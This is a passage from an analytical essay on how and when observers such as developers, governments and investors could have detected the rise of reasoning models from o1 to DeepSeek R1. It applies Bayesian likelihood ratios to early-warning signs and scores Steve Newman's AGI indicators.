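| 26 December 2024 | DeepSeek-V3 and its training cost | A strong model needs less compute than expected | About 3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 and its method | Other companies can reproduce the advance | No figure yet for the extra training |
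| 27 January 2025 | Nvidia's shares fall 17% | Investors have noticed | Nothing new |
| November 2025 | An analysis of benchmark trends | Progress sped up in 2024 | Too little data to explain why |

The basic idea behind reasoning models was public by early 2022. In January, Jason Wei and colleagues at Google showed that large models solve more problems when the prompt includes worked examples of reasoning. Two months later, Eric Zelikman and colleagues introduced STaR, which trains a model on its own reasoning when that reasoning leads to the right answer. On a test of common sense, their model did about as well as one 30 times its size.

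More inference compute also helped. According to Stanford, Google's Minerva scored 50.3% instead of 33.6% on competition mathematics problems when it generated many answers to each problem and chose the most common one, but the gain levelled off before 100 answers. In May 2023, Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI published a method for checking each step of a model's reasoning. Noam Brown, who had built poker programs that planned before acting, joined OpenAI that summer and said he would try to make such methods work generally.

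Later papers gave reasons for doubt. In February 2024, DeepSeek introduced R1's algorithm in a mathematics paper and reported that the algorithm raised the score of a model with 7 billion parameters from 46.8% to 51.7% on the same kind of problems. *T1* (2025), which appeared on the day DeepSeek released R1, cites that paper among several studies suggesting that reinforcement learning brought only modest gains in complex reasoning. The same algorithm had raised the score of R1-Zero, a model with 671 billion parameters, from 15.6% to 71.0% on AIME, a difficult mathematics exam for school students. The tests differ, so the two results don't measure how the gain grows with scale, but anyone judging the method by the small model would have badly underestimated it.

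### From Q* to o1-preview

OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on 17 November 2023 and agreed to reinstate him four days later. Reuters' *OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough ahead of CEO ouster* (2023) then reported that staff had written to the board about a powerful discovery. One source said a project called Q* could solve mathematics problems at the level of grade-school students, given vast computing resources. Reuters could not verify this. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI board’s ouster of Sam Altman followed potential AGI breakthrough* (2023) reported that a source had told The Verge the board never received such a letter.

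Skill at grade-school mathematics was a weak sign of a breakthrough to outsiders, since GPT-4 already scored about 92% on a standard set of such problems. Hetzner (2023), in *OpenAI staff reportedly warned the board about an AI breakthrough*, noted that Altman said the day before his dismissal that he had been in the room in the previous couple of weeks when the company pushed forward "the frontier of discovery". The remark is consistent with the reported breakthrough, but chief executives often talk this way.

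The next report, Reuters' *OpenAI working on new reasoning technology under code name ‘Strawberry’* (2024), was much more informative. It drew on an internal document and said that Q* was now called Strawberry. Two people had seen demonstrations early that year in which it answered science and mathematics questions beyond the reach of commercial models. A source compared the method to STaR and said OpenAI applied it after pretraining. An expert could therefore have made a good guess at the method two months before release. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) was more sceptical, pointing out that eight months of rumours had so far led only to GPT-4o, which mainly combined text and images in new ways.

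OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) showed that the method worked. On AIME, GPT-4o solved 9.3% of the problems on a single attempt, o1-preview solved 44.6%, and the unreleased full version of o1 solved 74.4%. On MMLU, a broader exam-style test, the improvement was less than 5 points. OpenAI also reported that AIME scores rose steadily with more reinforcement learning and more time to think, but its graphs did not show how much compute either used.

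A test of learning efficiency would have missed this first release. ARC Prize found that o1-preview did only about as well on ARC-AGI-1 as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an ordinary language model from Anthropic. Commercial motives also made the evidence harder to interpret. An analyst quoted by GZERO Media (2024) thought the reasoning still felt very early and linked the release's timing to OpenAI's attempt to raise money at a valuation of about $150 billion.

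### From o3 to the fall in Nvidia's shares

Scores on the learning test rose sharply three months later, with o3. François Chollet, quoted by Willison (2024), said that GPT models had taken four years to go from 0% to 5% on it. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reported that OpenAI had trained o3 on the test's public training puzzles and that o3's top score of 87.5% took 172 times as much compute as its score of 75.7%. OpenAI released a different version of o3 in April 2025. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's Nat McAleese credited o3's improvement over o1 to more reinforcement learning, which suggested that the method could produce further gains.

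DeepSeek gave compute trackers their first good figures. It reported that training V3 took 2.788 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips, or $5.6 million at $2 an hour, excluding earlier research and experiments. V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the usual formula puts its training compute at 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released five months earlier, used more than ten times as much compute and was no better on most tests.

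DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further. It did not publish the cost of this extra training, 147,000 chip-hours or $294,000, until September 2025. At the speed assumed earlier for an H100, that is about 2 × 10^23 FLOP, or 6% of V3's training compute. Yet R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, compared with 39.2% for V3. Even with perfect figures, anyone tracking only compute would have seen the two models as almost identical.

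Investors reacted late and drew a doubtful conclusion. On 27 January 2025, Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value as they worried that AI would need fewer chips. V3's low training cost had been public for a month, but R1 and DeepSeek's popular app made it widely known. Dario Amodei argued in his essay on DeepSeek that V3 was roughly in line with the usual fall in costs, and that companies would spend the savings on better models. Nvidia's shares recovered within about five months.

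The trend break was the slowest sign. Ho and colleagues published their analysis 14 months after o1-preview, and it dated the break to April 2024, before any reasoning model was publicly available. They gave GPT-4o a capability score of 1.77 and o1, at its highest setting, 2.28. If training compute had stayed the same, their formula would imply a compute-equivalent gain of about 21×. That probably overstates the training method's contribution, because o1 also used more inference compute and an unknown amount of extra training.

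### When each observer could have known

| Observer | Earliest realistic date | Evidence available |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | By November 2023 | Its own test scores and the models' written reasoning |
| Rival developer | July 2024 for the likely method, September 2024 for its value | Press reports, then o1-preview |
| Outside evaluator | Shortly before 12 September 2024 | Early access to o1-preview |
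| US government | Summer 2024 | A demonstration by OpenAI |
| Cloud provider | No clear date from usage data alone | Chip use, without its purpose |
| Public | 12 September 2024 | o1-preview and its published scores |

It is uncertain when OpenAI's researchers first saw the rise of reasoning models because they have not given a date. In Sequoia Capital's interview *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*, Lightman said he became convinced when a model trained with the new method beat all the company's specialised mathematics systems and, in its written reasoning, identified mistakes and tried another approach. Brown said he was persuaded during the same period. Both described years of work with many failed attempts, so even inside OpenAI the early results could have turned out to be another disappointment.

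Rivals were working on similar ideas. In July 2024, Google DeepMind announced AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, which R&D World described as systems for advanced mathematical reasoning. DeepSeek showed a preview of R1 on 20 November, ten weeks after o1-preview. A capable rival apparently needed only modest clues to develop a similar model, so governments had little time between o1-preview's release and the spread of the method.

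The US government got its early view without using legal powers. The reporting rule then in force applied to training runs above 10^26 FLOP, and o1 probably used less. The Information reported that OpenAI demonstrated Strawberry to national security officials that summer, apparently by choice. The American and British AI safety institutes also received early access to a research version of o1. Today's laws, as described earlier, still would not require a developer to report the method itself.

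A cloud provider would have had trouble telling this work from any other training. Microsoft, which supplied OpenAI's computers, may have learned about Strawberry directly as OpenAI's main investor, but an ordinary cloud provider would not have had that advantage.

### Combining several signs

The calculation used earlier for missing papers works for any sign. The observer takes the odds of a breakthrough, which are the probability that there has been one divided by the probability that there hasn't, and multiplies them by the sign's likelihood ratio. This ratio is the probability of seeing the sign if there has been a breakthrough, divided by the probability of seeing it if there hasn't. With several independent signs, the observer multiplies the odds by each sign's ratio.

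Suppose the initial probability of a breakthrough is 5%, or odds of 5/95 (0.053). On the figures used earlier, an alarm from the trend-break detector has a ratio of 0.90/0.38, or about 2.4, which raises the odds to 0.126 and the probability to about 11%. Now suppose a second, independent sign appears in 50% of cases with a breakthrough and 10% of those without, a ratio of 5. The odds rise to 0.63, so two fairly weak signs together raise the probability from 5% to about 39%.

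Multiplying the likelihood ratios of two signs is valid only if an error in one does not make an error in the other more likely. Suppose a report like the one on Q* has a ratio of 2, so that one report raises the probability from 5% to about 10%. An observer who counted three newspapers as three signs would multiply the ratios to get 8 and put the probability at 30%. But the second and third newspapers were repeating Reuters and would have done so whether or not its sources were right, so their true ratio was close to 1.

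Benchmark scores have the same problem. High scores on AIME, programming contests and science questions all came from o1 and its training on problems with checkable answers. An observer should group signs by their cause and ask what each new one adds to those already seen:

ratio for sign B after sign A = P(B if A and a breakthrough) / P(B if A but no breakthrough)

The absence of an expected sign is also evidence. Suppose that, after Q*, a real breakthrough had a 40% chance of leading to a product within eight months, and a false alarm had a 10% chance. Seeing no product in that time would then have a likelihood ratio of 0.6/0.9, or 0.67, and would lower the probability of a breakthrough from 10% to 7%. Axios's scepticism was therefore reasonable, though the lack of a product was weak evidence. If the new documents and demonstrations behind the Strawberry report were three times as likely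 with a breakthrough as without one, the probability would rise to about 18%. That would justify an official asking OpenAI for a demonstration, but not imposing restrictions.

All these ratios except the detector's false-alarm rate are guesses, and hindsight makes it tempting to choose larger ones. An institute could reduce that temptation by writing down its ratios before it looks for the signs, then checking over several years how often the events it gave a 20% chance happened.

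### The fire alarm that may never come

People may see the signs and still not act. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, argued this in his 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*. He cited an experiment in which Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a waiting room. People reported the smoke 75% of the time when they were alone, but only 10% of the time when two actors in the room ignored it. Yudkowsky concluded that a fire alarm works mainly by making it socially acceptable to leave, since everyone knows that everyone else has heard it. He expected no comparable signal before general AI arrives, because experts could always explain away the latest advance.

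The events of January 2025 fit part of this argument. V3's training cost had been public for a month, but Nvidia's shares fell sharply only when DeepSeek was being widely discussed, so public attention seems to have mattered more than new information.

Katja Grace replied to Yudkowsky in her 2021 essay *Beyond fire alarms*. She argued that as evidence builds up and people discuss it, they often deal with dangers without any single event that makes action acceptable. She also doubted that embarrassment was the main reason for inaction on AI, and suggested ways groups can make it easier to speak up.

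Rival developers' behaviour supports Grace's argument, because they followed o1 within weeks without waiting for a shared alarm. They also stood to profit, whereas a government that responds early may end up worse off if the danger never materialises. On 20 January 2025, the day DeepSeek released R1, President Trump revoked the American reporting rule. He had promised this before the election, so the revocation is weak evidence of how officials judged the new models, but it weakened the tracking system just as the evidence against relying on that system became public.

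Yudkowsky's argument is a good reason to agree on a response before a sign appears. If two independent signs automatically led to a closed technical review within two weeks, no official would have to be the first to sound worried. The review would also cost little enough that officials could tolerate several false alarms.

### Checking Newman's indicators

In *Are we on the brink of AGI?*, Steve Newman, a software entrepreneur who helped create what became Google Docs, tried to list in advance the signs that AGI was coming soon (Newman, 2025). He published the list on 6 January 2025, between the announcement of o3 and the release of R1. He defined AGI as AI that could cost-effectively replace people in more than 95% of economic activity. If it was coming within about four years, he expected major progress on many of the signs in 2025 and on nearly all of them in 2026.

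| Indicator | What had happened by late 2026 | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning keeps improving and spreads beyond mathematics and code | Large gains in mathematics and unfamiliar games, less clear evidence for open-ended work | Mostly |
| AI does work that doesn't fit in a tidy chat | Agents carry out research tasks at AI companies, often with human help | Partly |
| Models become harder to trick | Better results on some tests, but no clear measure for everyday use | Unclear |
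| People widely use agents, including for long tasks | Rapid growth in programming, less evidence elsewhere | Partly |
| AI adapts to a job like a new employee and spreads beyond early adopters | Wider use, but little evidence of learning on the job | Partly |
| A larger model brings a broad jump, preferably in 2025 | GPT-4.5 did not, and developers rarely disclose the size of later models | Not in 2025 |
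| Spending on data centres grows geometrically | Large technology companies kept increasing it | Yes |
| At least one breakthrough a year comparable to reasoning models | No agreed example | Unclear |

GPT-4.5 was OpenAI's largest model when it came out in February 2025. Ho and colleagues give it a capability of 2.09, which is 0.32 above GPT-4o but below o1. At the frontier's average pace, a gain of 0.32 takes about seven months, and GPT-4.5 came out nine months after GPT-4o. Reasoning models kept improving that year, from 2.28 for o1 to 2.65 for GPT-5, or about 0.55 units a year, the same as the long-run average.

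Judgements about agents changed quickly. Wiblin recounts that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy called them "slop" in October 2025 and "alien tools" two months later. After reviewing the evidence of acceleration, Wiblin found it less decisive than it first looked and noted that models still struggled with complex, real-world tasks. Someone checking the list might have reached opposite verdicts in October and December 2025.

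Overall, events have been closer to Newman's fast scenario than to his slow one, in which agents would still disappoint well past 2030. But he set few numerical thresholds, so reasonable people could score his list differently. For example, "widespread adoption" could mean 10% of companies or 60%.

The breakthrough indicator matters most for looking beyond compute, but it is the hardest to check. A company could have found a method as important as the one behind o1 and used it in a released model without telling anyone. Newman thought the most important question was how much AI was speeding up AI research, but he left it off his public list because outsiders might not be able to answer it. METR's estimate for Anthropic now gives outsiders a partial answer.
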